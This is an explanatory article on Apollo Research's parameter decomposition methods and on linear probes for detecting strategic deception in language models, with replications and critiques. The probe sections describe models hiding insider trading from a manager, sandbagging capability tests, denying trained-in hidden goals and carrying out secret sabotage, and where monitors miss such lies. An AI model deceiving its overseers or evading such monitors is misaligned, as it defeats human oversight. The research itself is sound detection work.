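In January 2025, Apollo researchers Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Lee Sharkey published attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. APD splits a network's weights into parts, each meant to implement one mechanism, meaning a piece of the computation that people can describe on its own. Sharkey had the idea of looking for rarely used directions in the weights and first proposed the three requirements the parts must meet. Bushnaq worked out the theory behind these requirements and a way to estimate which parts matter for a given input.

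A month earlier, Apollo Research had described the same method under the name Sparse Parameter Decomposition (SPD), and reported that the team had spent six months on it, mostly with toy problems. The code, which Apollo Research published as *APD*, kept the package name "spd". The successor that Goodfire presented in June 2025, stochastic parameter decomposition, is also called SPD.

### A network as a sum of vectors

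A network keeps its weights in matrices, usually several per layer, but anyone can write them out as one long list. A network with a million weights is then a single vector in a space with a million dimensions, which the team called parameter space. APD looks for other vectors in the same space, the parameter components, that add up to the network's own:

θ = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ

Here θ is the original network and each *P* is a component. For example, a network with three weights, (2, −1, 3), could be the sum of (2, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 2). Both components hold a share of the third weight, so one weight can serve several mechanisms. The list of weights covers every layer, so one component can hold weights from several layers.

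The team gave the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. This knowledge may be spread across many neurons in several layers, but the team argued that a single vector in parameter space implements it. Removing that vector should change the output on texts where the network uses the fact and leave it unchanged elsewhere.

The method assumes that mechanisms combine by addition, which the team called parameter linearity. Theoretical constructions such as the nine-neuron grid with twelve tasks have this property, but whether trained networks do is an empirical question. A reader commenting on *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, Apollo Research's summary of the method on the Alignment Forum, pointed to research on "task arithmetic", where weights were also found to combine linearly. A team member agreed that this research was suggestive, but noted that it mostly concerns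 editing models and comparing similar ones.

Filan found it odd that a component may contain arbitrary mixtures of weights, such as three times one weight minus twice another. Sharkey answered that APD should not be built on the assumption that mechanisms line up with individual neurons. If a network does favour its neurons, he expected APD to reveal this without that assumption.

### Faithful, minimal and simple

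There are infinitely many ways to write a vector as a sum, so the team set three demands:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few components as possible to reproduce its output on any one input.
- Simplicity: each component uses as little computational machinery as possible, which the team measured by adding up the ranks of its weight matrices.

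Each of the three criteria rules out a useless decomposition. Without simplicity, the whole network could count as a single component, which adds up exactly to the original and is the only one any input needs. Without minimality, researchers could split each matrix into arbitrary rank-one pieces that are simple and add up correctly, even though nearly every input would need all of them. Without faithfulness, a set of small specialist networks could imitate the original's behaviour and reveal nothing about how it works.

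The team derived the balance between minimality and simplicity from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest. To describe what a network does on one input, a researcher lists the active components. Picking one out of *n* takes log₂ *n* bits, and recording how strongly it acts takes some number of bits, *m*, for each rank. The cost of an input is then

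sum over active components of (log₂ *n* + *m* × rank)

With 1,024 components and *m* set to 8, describing a rank-one component takes 10 bits to identify it and 8 bits for its rank, so two of them take 36 bits. If the two merge into one rank-two component, it takes 10 + 16 = 26 bits. Merging saves 10 bits when an input needs both and adds 8 when it needs only one, so it shortens the average description if the two are active together in more than 44% of the cases where either is active. A larger *m* raises this threshold and keeps the parts small, while an *m* of zero merges everything back into the original network. The principle does not fix *m*, so researchers still have to choose how finely to divide the network.

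Gradient training can't minimise a matrix's rank directly, because rank jumps from one whole number to the next. APD instead penalises singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. The simplicity loss adds up the singular values of the active components, each raised to a power *p*, which was 0.9 or 1 in the experiments. For example, one matrix might have singular values of 1.41 and 0, and another of the same overall size might have 1 and 1. With *p* at 1, their penalties are 1.41 and 2, so training favours the first matrix, which has rank one.

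### The pentagon as five parts

The toy model of superposition by Elhage and colleagues, which represents five features in a plane, illustrates what a good decomposition looks like. Each column of its weight matrix *W* is the vector for one feature.

| | Column A | Column B | Column C | Column D | Column E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *W* | (1, 0) | (0.31, 0.95) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, −0.59) | (0.31, −0.95) |
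| Part A | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Part B | (0, 0) | (0.31, 0.95) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Parts C, D and E follow the same pattern. The five parts are faithful because they add up to *W*, and each has rank one. They are also minimal. When only A is on, part A alone gives the same output as the whole network, 0.69 for A and zero for the rest.

*W* has rank two, while the ranks of the parts add up to five. The decomposition is still simpler by APD's standard, which counts only the components needed for a given input. With A on, their total rank is one, compared with two for *W*. Singular value decomposition, like the local interaction basis, could return only two parts here.

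### One training step

The components start as random vectors, and training adjusts them while the original network stays frozen. Each step runs the network forwards twice:

1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs and record its outputs.
2. Compute the gradient of each output with respect to every weight.
3. Use the gradients to estimate how much each component matters for each input. This estimate is the component's attribution.
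4. Rank the attributions across the whole batch and keep the largest, an average of *k* per input.
5. For each input, add up the selected components and run the network again with only these weights.
6. Compare the two outputs, add the faithfulness and simplicity losses, and adjust the components to lower the total.

The total loss is

loss = (squared difference between θ and the sum of the components) + β × (difference between the two outputs) + γ × (simplicity penalty)

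where β and γ set the weight of the last two terms. The attribution of a component *P* on an input *x* is

*A*(*x*) = √( average over outputs *o* of ( sum over weights *w* of ∂*f*ₒ/∂*w* × *P*(*w*) )² )

Here *f*ₒ is one of the network's outputs and *P*(*w*) is the component's share of the weight *w*. Multiplying each gradient by that share and summing the products estimates how much removing the component would change the output. Squaring the estimates stops positive and negative effects on different outputs from cancelling.

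In the pentagon with only A on, the sum for part A is 2 at output A and zero at the other four outputs, which gives part A an attribution of 0.89. The other parts get an attribution of zero. The ranking is right but the size is not, because removing part A lowers output A by only 0.69.

Suppose that early in training one component holds 60% of column A and 40% of column B, and another holds the other 40% of A and 60% of B. When A is on, the first component has the larger attribution (0.54 against 0.36). If *k* allows just one component, the second run uses only the first and returns 0.05 for A instead of 0.69. Training corrects the error by increasing the first component's share of A. Inputs with B on likewise increase the second component's share of B. The faithfulness loss keeps the totals fixed, so each component loses its share of the other column, and the two end up as parts A and B.

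Because the components are chosen across a batch, an input with three active features can use three components and an input with none can use none. In the pentagon experiment, each feature was active 5% of the time, so about three in four inputs had no active features. The team set *k* to 0.211, which selects 432 components for 2,048 inputs.

The team also wanted to exclude components that cancel each other out. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 4, and its components multiply it by 4, 5 and −5. The components add up to the right total, and removing the last two together changes nothing, but removing only one of them makes the network multiply by 9 or −1. The team's strict definition therefore requires that removing any combination of inactive components, fully or partly, leaves the output unchanged. With 130 components there are more than 10³⁸ combinations, so APD does not train for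 this condition directly. The team tested it afterwards on random combinations in one kind of network.

### Recovering features from superposition

The first experiments used the toy model in two sizes, with 5 features in 2 dimensions and with 40 features in 10. The team matched each column of *W* to the component containing the most similar column, then compared the two columns' directions and lengths. The average cosine similarity was 0.998 in the small model and 0.996 in the larger one, where 1 means identical directions. The components' columns were too short, at 89% and 94% of the original lengths.

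The missing length was in other components. The team suspected that these were learning to reproduce the network's errors, and the pentagon shows how that could happen. When A and C are on together, the original network wrongly outputs 0.31 for B. Parts A and C alone output nothing for B, so they reproduce this error only if one of them also contains a bit of column B.

The smaller model was also hard to train. The team got its result only by calculating attributions from the components' sum instead of the original network, a change that didn't help elsewhere. They blamed the difficulty on heavy interference between five features in two dimensions, and found the larger model easier to train. They started with 50 components for the larger model's 40 features because some components "die" during training, meaning they stop being active on any input.

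### More functions than neurons

The second network was a new toy model meant to compute more functions than it has neurons, which the team called compressed computation. It receives 100 numbers between −1 and 1, each of them non-zero only 1% of the time. A fixed random matrix spreads them over a residual stream 1,000 numbers wide. A single layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads from the stream and writes back to it, and the same random matrix, transposed, turns the result into 100 outputs. The target for each output is

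*y* = *x* + ReLU(*x*)

The residual stream already carries *x*, so the neurons only need to compute the 100 ReLUs. Using one neuron per function would cover only 50 of them. The trained network did better than that on average, and approximated all 100 functions about equally well. For an input of 1, it gave about 1.6 instead of the correct 2.

The team decomposed the neurons' input and output weights, starting with 130 components. They added a loss for the activations inside the layer because the components might otherwise reach the right output by a different computation, as had happened with pure end-to-end sparse autoencoders. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component used largely the same neurons as the original network used for that function.

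To check whether the components could be removed independently, the team switched off a random half of them. The error rose only a little when they spared the components responsible for the active inputs, but a lot when the half included those components. In both tests the errors fell into two clusters, because some components also held part of a second function.

Much of this mixing came from *k*. An input had one active feature on average, but the team set *k* to 1.28 so that a batch would almost never contain more active features than selected components. APD had to fill the spare places, so it spread certain functions over several components. Those functions had large errors when the team allowed only one component per input. Lowering *k* to 1 reduced the problem, but then more components held two complete functions.

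The third network had the same task but split the 50 neurons into two layers of 25, so many functions needed neurons in both layers. Starting from 200 components, APD again found components for individual functions, including ones that spanned the two layers, but more components held two functions than before. Restricting every component to rank one in each weight matrix largely removed both kinds of mixing, since a rank-one matrix can't hold two functions. The successor method later built in this restriction.

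### Was the compressed network really computing 100 functions?

Later in 2025, a group supervised by Heimersheim, one of APD's developers, cast doubt on the second network. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, they traced its advantage to a side effect of the random matrix. The matrix's 100 directions are almost perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so each output also picks up roughly 3% of every other active input. The neurons therefore had a second task, correcting this mixing.

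The good performance came from the second task. A simple solution that computes half the functions perfectly and ignores the rest has an average squared error of 0.083 per active feature, and the trained network reached about 0.06. The group separated the two tasks and varied the strength of the mixing. The network's advantage over the simple solution grew with the mixing and disappeared without it. When they moved a trained network to a version of the task without mixing and continued training, its error immediately rose to the level of the simple solution or above. The neurons' directions also lay mostly among the 50 strongest directions of the mixing matrix.

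APD's developers were cautious from the start, choosing the term "compressed computation" because they suspected that the network depended less on sparse inputs than real computation in superposition should. Despite the new result, the components still match how the weights handle each input, and researchers can still remove most of them independently. But the team had judged APD against an assumed answer of one mechanism per ReLU, and part of what the weights do is correct the mixing. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that APD can separate functions that really share neurons. The same doubt applies to the two-layer network, which has the same random matrix and task. The toy model of superposition is unaffected, but it tests how a network stores features more than how it computes with them.

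The setup can be fixed by removing the residual connection and training on the fourth power of the errors, which penalizes large errors more than squaring does. The 50 neurons then learn all 100 ReLUs about equally well, with each function using five to seven neurons.

### Tests of mechanisms

Filan had a related worry, that the experiments were mostly about representing inputs, whereas APD was supposed to find steps in a computation. Sharkey shared this worry and said the team had found it hard to train networks with several steps whose correct decomposition they knew. He suggested a test in which a network compresses its inputs, rotates the result, and then expands it. Every input needs the whole rotation, so APD should return the rotation as one component, separate from the components for individual features. He could not remember whether the team had made this work.

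The closest they came was a network that Mendel wrote by hand, described in the appendix. Its inputs are a number *x* and four on-off switches, one for each of four curves. Each curve is the sum of a sine and a cosine, and the network adds up the curves whose switches are on. It approximates each curve with ten neurons, typically spread across both of its two layers, and no two curves share a neuron. The correct decomposition therefore has four components, one per curve.

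APD approximately recovered the network's mechanisms, and the curves it reproduced were almost identical to the network's. But some components contained weights that don't exist in the original network, and in one layer the output weights of two components ended up in other components. The team said that it had picked this example from many runs, and that small changes in the settings led to very different results. One possible cause is that the simplicity loss counts rank separately in every weight matrix. A component with a single weight in some layer adds an extra rank there, so moving that weight to a component already active in the layer lowers the loss. For the same reason, APD may treat a computation spread over two layers as more complex than the same computation in one, although the team wanted a measure that ignored such differences.

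### Real parts or the shortest description

Filan also asked why APD should find the mechanisms a network actually has, since it might use components 1, 3 and 5 on one input and 2, 4 and 6 on another, even if both inputs rely on the same mechanisms. Sharkey replied that training pushes the selected components towards what the network does, so inputs that share a mechanism should end up sharing a component.

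This reply seems to assume that a network has a true set of parts, but Sharkey was undecided about that. Even a network that someone designed can be described just as accurately with more parts, or more complicated ones, than the designer used. The designer's description is better because it is shorter. Sharkey thought the same might be true of trained networks, where people would just prefer the simplest explanation that fits.

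If the three demands define what a mechanism is, finding a decomposition that meets them cannot show that the network is "really" built that way. The definition is still useful. The team proposed defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. Earlier definitions had trouble excluding artificial features such as "cat or car". Under APD, a combined cat-and-car component would be more complex than either separate one and active more often, so the method should tend to separate them.

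The decomposition also depends on the inputs. Filan imagined applying APD to a car, where the steering wheel and the speedometer are both at work whenever the car is moving. Describing them as one part takes no more bits than describing them separately, and fewer by the count above. Sharkey accepted that APD might merge them, and said it depends on which function of the car people want to explain. For a driver who ignores speed, the speedometer makes no difference to getting from A to B, so the method could leave it out. They agreed that APD can only separate mechanisms if the inputs include cases where one matters without the other. For a language model, this would require very varied text.

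### Settings, gradients and memory

The team chose *k* by searching for values that gave the answer it already knew, which would be impossible for a language model because the answer is unknown. The results depended even more on the relative weights of the three losses, and Sharkey told Filan that a poor choice could leave some features unlearned or make training fail. When Filan asked whether the minimum description length principle should settle such choices, Sharkey said that researchers would still have to decide how much error to accept and how strictly to measure simplicity. He hoped there would at least be a clear trade-off curve between error and simplicity. Apollo Research suspected that using a fixed *k* at all caused the mixed components. The team had tried penalising attributions directly instead, but this worked less well, and it did not understand why.

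APD's reliance on gradients was another weakness, because of the softmax saturation that a commenter had already raised for the local interaction basis. Suppose an attention head gives one word a score of 10 and another a score of 0. The softmax assigns the first word a weight of 0.99995. Estimated from the gradient, setting the first score to 0 would lower this weight by about 0.0005, but the true drop is 0.5, a thousand times as much. APD could therefore overlook a component that is essential to attention. The team considered switching to integrated gradients or learning directly which components each input needs.

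Each component is as large as the full set of weights being decomposed, so the components take up a lot of memory even in a toy network. In the one-layer compressed network, the team decomposed 100,000 weights, so 130 components need 13 million numbers. If the number of mechanisms grows in proportion to the number of weights, the memory needed grows with the square of the network's size.

The team had several replies. Theories of computation in superposition suggest that a network can fit many mechanisms only if each has low rank or is confined to a few layers. A rank-one component in the same network needs only 2,100 numbers, 1,050 for each of its two matrices, so 130 components need 273,000. Researchers could also decompose one layer at a time. The team argued that sparse autoencoders might need at least as many computing resources, since fully describing a network would require one at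 every layer and a description of the connections between them. Nobody had measured either method's requirements on a large model, so this was a guess.

Sharkey told Filan that the two main priorities were making APD less sensitive to its settings and reducing the compute it needed. Both would make it easier to study attention and to apply the method to larger networks whose mechanisms nobody knew in advance.

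## February 2025: linear probes for deception

One month after introducing attribution-based parameter decomposition, Apollo published its most direct test of the plan to find deception inside models. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, examines whether linear probes can tell from a model's activations that it is deceiving someone. The co-authors included Heimersheim, who had just helped develop parameter decomposition, and Hobbhahn, Apollo's director. The team studied Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with about 70 billion weights.

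### How a probe works

A linear probe multiplies each activation at one layer by a weight of its own, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

For example, a probe with weights 1 and −2 and a constant of 0.5 gives the activations 3 and 1 a score of 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, turns this score into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)), here 0.82. Training adjusts the weights so that examples labelled deceptive get probabilities near 1 and honest ones get probabilities near 0. The language model doesn't change, and because it computes the activations anyway, running the probe takes almost no extra computation.

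The labels have to come from people. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, describe three probes from the Apollo paper, each with its own examples:

- Instructed pairs. The same factual statement follows an instruction to be honest in one copy and an instruction to be dishonest in the other. The probe trains on the activations at each token of the statement except the last five.
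- Role-play. A character in a short scenario has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.
- Self-description. The question "Are you being deceptive?" gets the answers "Yes" and "No", and the probe is simply the difference between the two sets of activations. Apollo's researchers reversed its direction because it worked better that way.

The researchers scored a whole reply by averaging the scores of its tokens, so a three-token reply with scores of 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 would get 0.5. They then tested the probes in situations very unlike the training statements. In one, Llama played the stock trader from Apollo's 2023 simulation and hid its insider trading from its manager. In another, it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous capabilities.

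### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

The probe separated honest from deceptive replies with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the test. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In practice, a monitor needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm, and AUROC does not measure how many lies it would catch at that threshold. Apollo chose a threshold intended to flag 1% of ordinary chatbot replies that had nothing to do with deception. According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), the reported result at this threshold was at least 96% of deceptive replies caught.

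If a company monitored a million harmless replies and 100 deceptive ones, and the probe flagged 10,000 harmless replies and 96 deceptive ones, only about one flagged reply in 105 would be deceptive. That is too many false alarms for people to act on directly, but a slower, more expensive check could be run on only the 10,096 flagged replies instead of about a million.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, could reproduce the 96% only by copying what looked like a mistake in Apollo's released code. The code pooled the tokens of all the ordinary replies and set the threshold at the score that 1% of tokens exceeded. To get a 1% false-alarm rate for replies, the code would have to average the token scores within each reply before setting the threshold. The two thresholds can differ when replies vary in length. For example, if 97 replies of 200 tokens have low scores and three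 replies of five tokens have high scores, the short replies contain only 15 of the 19,415 tokens, less than 0.1%. The pooled threshold can then lie below the scores of all three short replies and raise false alarms on 3% of replies.

With the threshold corrected, the detection rate fell to 73.2%, so the original threshold must have been too low and the true false-alarm rate above 1%. The replication may not match the original exactly, since Cooney and colleagues describe training on only the last five tokens of shortened statements, while von Klinski and colleagues describe using all the tokens before the cut. But the error is in the threshold, which is set in a separate step from training, and it does not affect the AUROC, which needs no threshold.

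Apollo's researchers had been cautious even about the higher figure. They thought probes were promising as one of several layers of future monitoring, but not good enough to be a robust defence on their own.

### Deception or text about deception

A high score might mean that the model is deceiving someone or only that the conversation is about deception. Apollo's probes partly respond to the topic, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues themselves noted that the deception in their tests was visible in the transcript or in the model's written reasoning. The insider trader's messages, for example, show that it received a tip and then denied it. But the founding argument for looking inside models was about cases where the behaviour doesn't reveal the deception. Apollo's tests could show that the activations contain a signal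 of deception, but not that the signal would still be there in cases where reading the text is not enough.

Chughtai later moved to Google DeepMind. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argued that nobody has examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, because the label depends on what a model believes and wants. A poker player bluffs because of what the other player will think, while an opossum plays dead by reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably acting more by reflex, like the opossum.

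They had the same doubt about the insider-trading test. Its prompt gives the model an elaborate persona as a trading bot called Alpha, so the model may be trying to mislead its manager or may be writing a story in which a bot does so. Some evidence from other tests favours the second reading. When Smith and colleagues cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President, it described its own posture and steady voice between lines of dialogue, as a novelist might. When asked directly, larger models mostly judged prompts of this kind implausible.

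Models sometimes give false answers for reasons other than deception. Gemma, a smaller Google model, was told to reply with a single letter to a question from someone who claimed to be making a bioweapon. It gave a wrong letter and then often said it had done so on purpose, which would undermine any attempt to deceive.

These objections mean that a good score on the existing tests is weak evidence that probes can detect real strategic deception, though they don't show that probes fail to detect it. One workaround is to detect any statement that a model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Most of the later studies do this, although Smith and colleagues pointed out that it still requires knowing what the model believes.

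### Tests on other kinds of lying

Von Klinski and colleagues, mostly at the German research institute Fraunhofer HHI, had Llama answer factual questions as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and 13 other characters with false beliefs. They compared these answers with true ones it gave as an ordinary assistant. Each kind of answer had its own system prompt (the opening instructions that set a model's role), so a probe could do well just by detecting the prompt. They therefore repeated the test with both answers after the same character prompt.

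Another test separated telling the truth from following instructions. The model was told to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the probe scored a correct answer in round brackets against a wrong answer in square brackets. The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers as more honest than false ones.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
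|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, instructed pairs | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Apollo, role-play | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The character tests are not quite fair to Apollo, since a model playing a flat-earther need not be trying to mislead anyone. The bracket test is more damaging. The instructed-pairs probe ranked the obedient wrong answer as more honest 83% of the time. In its training data, a true statement that follows an instruction to be dishonest is labelled "deceptive". Such a statement is also disobedient, so the probe could have learned to treat disobedience as a sign of deception. The third probe in the table did well partly because its training data included cases where the model had to disobey to tell the truth. Its perfect score on the bracket test is therefore unsurprising, and its result on the characters is better evidence.

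Models seem to represent some lies differently from others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that earlier probes on Llama-3.3-70B missed sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. Probes carried over to sycophancy better in base models, which have not been trained as chatbots, so chat training may increase the difference between sycophantic lies and other kinds. A probe trained on every kind of lie in the study did well on all of them.

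Cooney and colleagues tested whether probes work on models that learned to lie in training, without being prompted to. They fine-tuned two Qwen models with about 27 billion weights to have a hidden belief or habit and to deny it. One version believes the user is female. It translates "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine form of the verb but, when asked, answers that it has no information about the user's gender. To check that the models held these beliefs, the team kept only answers where the belief appeared in the written reasoning.

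They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. Apollo's probe scored 0.85 when a prompt told the models to lie and 0.52 on models trained to lie. A new probe, which reads the model's answer to "did you lie in the last message?", scored 0.81 and 0.65 on the same two tests. A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the models trained to lie, at 0.82, though the team had selected the lies using that same reasoning.

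Apollo's probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained liars, so its scores contained some information. Much of the failure came from the threshold, which the team had set on ordinary chat and was wrong for these models. In a real audit, there would be no labelled lies to use for resetting it.

Cooney and colleagues thought it plausible that a lie detector could contribute to an audit alongside other tools. They thought a stronger hope, that a detector could support a claim such as "this model has no secret goal, with 95% probability", was far from achievable.

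### Do probes add to reading the text?

A language model that reads transcripts can catch many lies too, so a probe is worth adding only if it catches something this monitor misses. Avi Parrack, Carlo Leonardo Attubato and Heimersheim tested this in 2025 by comparing a text monitor that was given the probe's scores with the same monitor without them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the scores helped only weakly, and that they made the monitor worse on the one dataset where the text alone was enough to determine what was true. In AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, the best text-only tools beat those that read activations.

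The strongest result in favour of probes came in October 2026. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI trained probes on 163,016 labelled transcripts. Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens at once. Following a technique from the Apollo paper, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" after each action and read the activations at the answer.

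Researchers tested the probes on AI agents that had been told to carry out a secret task alongside the user's. On one set of these tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. On another set, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The gap was larger at a 1% false-alarm rate. After sabotage began, one probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps than a text monitor did.

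The comparison somewhat favours the probes because the monitors could not see the agents' reasoning, and those built on the strongest commercial models did poorly because the providers blocked many requests. The team also set each detector's threshold on the test data and warned that false alarms could be a problem in realistic use. But the probes cost far less to run, and they were still improving with more training data.

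Hollinsworth and colleagues also added a test that Apollo's work had lacked, in which two models deny having the same hidden goal in the same words, but only one is lying. A reader could not tell which one from the text alone, but the probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%. Across eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, the probe scored above 90% on five. It scored 81% and 83% on the two that hide a belief about the user's gender, and 63% on one that deliberately fails at maths. The team found evidence that the maths model may not believe it has the goal unless it has just seen an example of its own behaviour.

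This is good evidence that activations can be used to detect a lie that isn't apparent from the text. However, a much simpler method, comparing how likely the model was to confess with how likely it was to deny, did as well. Its median AUROC was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe. The simpler method needs the probabilities of the model's possible answers, but no activations.

### Probes and the founding plan

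Apollo's deception detector was a linear probe and used neither sparse autoencoders nor parameter decomposition. Like sparse autoencoders, it relies on the idea that a concept can correspond to a direction in activation space, but it does not need a list of the model's features or an account of its mechanisms. In 2023, Hobbhahn hoped for a check light enough to run while a model is in use and a more intensive analysis that searches its weights before release. The probe is a first version of the light check, though Apollo built it without the science that was supposed to come first.

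Analysing the mechanisms behind a probe's score could still be useful, because the score alone doesn't show what the probe responds to. Researchers had to build special tests to discover that one of Apollo's probes responds to obedience, which such an analysis might have revealed directly. Nobody has demonstrated this on a deception probe, and the evidence available in 2025 mostly favoured simple tools. DeepMind's linear probes had beaten sparse autoencoders at finding harmful requests. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited work at Anthropic on whether Claude recognises that it is being tested, where adding a vector to the activations had worked better than complex methods.

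### Can interpretability find deceptive AI?

In a 2025 post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, argued that interpretability is not a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, though he had once believed it was. He was responding to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who hoped that looking inside models might make it possible to systematically block all jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules).

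Nanda accepted that faking one's thoughts seems harder than faking one's behaviour, but he objected that people who use this argument hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability does not meet either. Current tools miss things, and researchers have no ground truth for measuring progress. They can find signs of deception, but to show that there is none they would have to understand nearly all of a model, including its many rare and odd rules of thumb. He wanted interpretability to be one part of a portfolio, with lightweight probes triggering more demanding checks. He later told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a boring technique that works.

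One commenter cited an accuracy of 95 to 99% for Apollo's probes and asked whether they changed Nanda's view. He replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models. The later failures on trained liars and role-played characters support his doubt.

Another commenter defended the strict form of the founding argument, which is that if a dangerous model behaves exactly like a safe one on every test, some access to the internals is necessary to tell them apart. Nanda's argument doesn't refute this, since a method can be necessary and still unreliable. The commenter conceded that such cases might never arise.

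Others argued about how much understanding would be enough. One suggested that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, where any deception would have to be. Someone replied that the best explanations so far account for 20 to 50% of the tiny parts of models they cover. Nanda agreed that the idea might help if it were feasible, but worried that many harmless-looking pieces could combine into something nobody expected. A more optimistic reader thought that interpretability need only show whether deception is rising or falling from one model to the next. That would be much easier than proving its absence, but it would still require a detector whose errors stay about the same as models change, and the threshold problems that Cooney and colleagues found make that hard to assume.

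## June 2025: stochastic parameter decomposition

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey presented a successor to APD that takes much less memory and tuning. They had done most of the work at Apollo but published it from Goodfire. Like APD, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) looks for parts that add up to the network's weights, with only a few parts mattering for any one input. The two methods differ in the shape of the parts, how they estimate which parts matter for an input, and how they test those estimates.

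### Rank-one subcomponents

APD's full-sized components waste memory if most mechanisms have a low rank and occupy only a few layers. SPD instead writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙᵀ

Each subcomponent reads from a direction *v* and writes to a direction *u*, and a computer has to store only these two vectors. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, the size of those that feed GPT2-small's neurons, that means 3,840 numbers per subcomponent instead of about 2.36 million. Ten thousand subcomponents would take 38 million numbers, compared with 24 billion for ten thousand full-size matrices.

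SPD can use more subcomponents than the matrix's rank, so it can still return five parts for the pentagon's rank-two matrix. Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, which is as simple as a matrix can be, so SPD no longer needs the simplicity loss. But it splits a mechanism that has a higher rank or spans several layers into pieces that researchers must group afterwards. SPD also leaves the biases whole, as a single part that is always active.

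### Causal importance and the losses

For each input, every subcomponent has a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1, which describes how far one can scale the subcomponent down without changing the network's output. At 0, one can remove the subcomponent completely, and at 1 it has to stay at full strength.

Measuring this directly would mean trying too many combinations, so SPD trains a small network for each subcomponent to predict it. In most experiments, each network had 16 hidden neurons. Its only input is a single number, the amount of the direction *v* in the matrix's input activations.

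At each training step, SPD draws a random number *r* between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *r*

An importance of 0.9 allows only scaling between 0.9 and 1, so with *r* at 0.5 the subcomponent keeps 95% of its strength. An importance of 0 allows any scaling between 0 and 1, and the same *r* leaves 50%. The network then runs with the scaled subcomponents, and SPD compares its output with the original. The total loss has four terms:

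loss = faithfulness + β₁ × (output error, all matrices scaled) + β₂ × (output error, one matrix scaled at a time) + β₃ × (sum of *g*ᵖ)

The faithfulness term is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. The output error is the KL divergence for a language model and the squared error for a toy network. Scaling one matrix at a time gives a less noisy signal than scaling them all at once. The last term pushes importances towards zero. Without it, the small networks could get a perfect output by giving every subcomponent an importance of 1.

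SAE penalties usually avoid exponents above 1, because an SAE could then lower its penalty by splitting one active feature into many. SPD can use an exponent of *p* = 2 because splitting an essential subcomponent in half produces two essential subcomponents, each with an importance near 1, which raises the penalty.

### Why random ablation is a better test than gradients

SPD changes the weights and measures the result, whereas a gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change. In the saturated attention head that caused trouble for APD, with scores of 10 and 0, the gradient understated the effect of removing the first score by a factor of a thousand. If one subcomponent produces the score of 10 and SPD wrongly gives it an importance of 0, random scaling takes the score below 2.2 in 22% of draws. The attention weight on the corresponding word then falls from almost 1 to less than 0.9.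 If the output depends on that word, the error rises and training increases the subcomponent's importance.

Random scaling also tests subcomponents in combination, which exposes parts that cancel out. For example, a network that multiplies by 4 might be split into 4, 5 and −5. If SPD scales the last two by 0.8 and 0.3, the network multiplies by 4 + 4 − 1.5 = 6.5 instead of 4. Heimersheim suggested training on an early version of this test, which the developers had previously used only as a check.

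Scaling each subcomponent down exactly to its importance would allow a false decomposition. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* (2025), an explanatory post on LessWrong, shows this with an identity matrix that returns a two-dimensional input unchanged. The correct decomposition has two subcomponents, and every input needs both.

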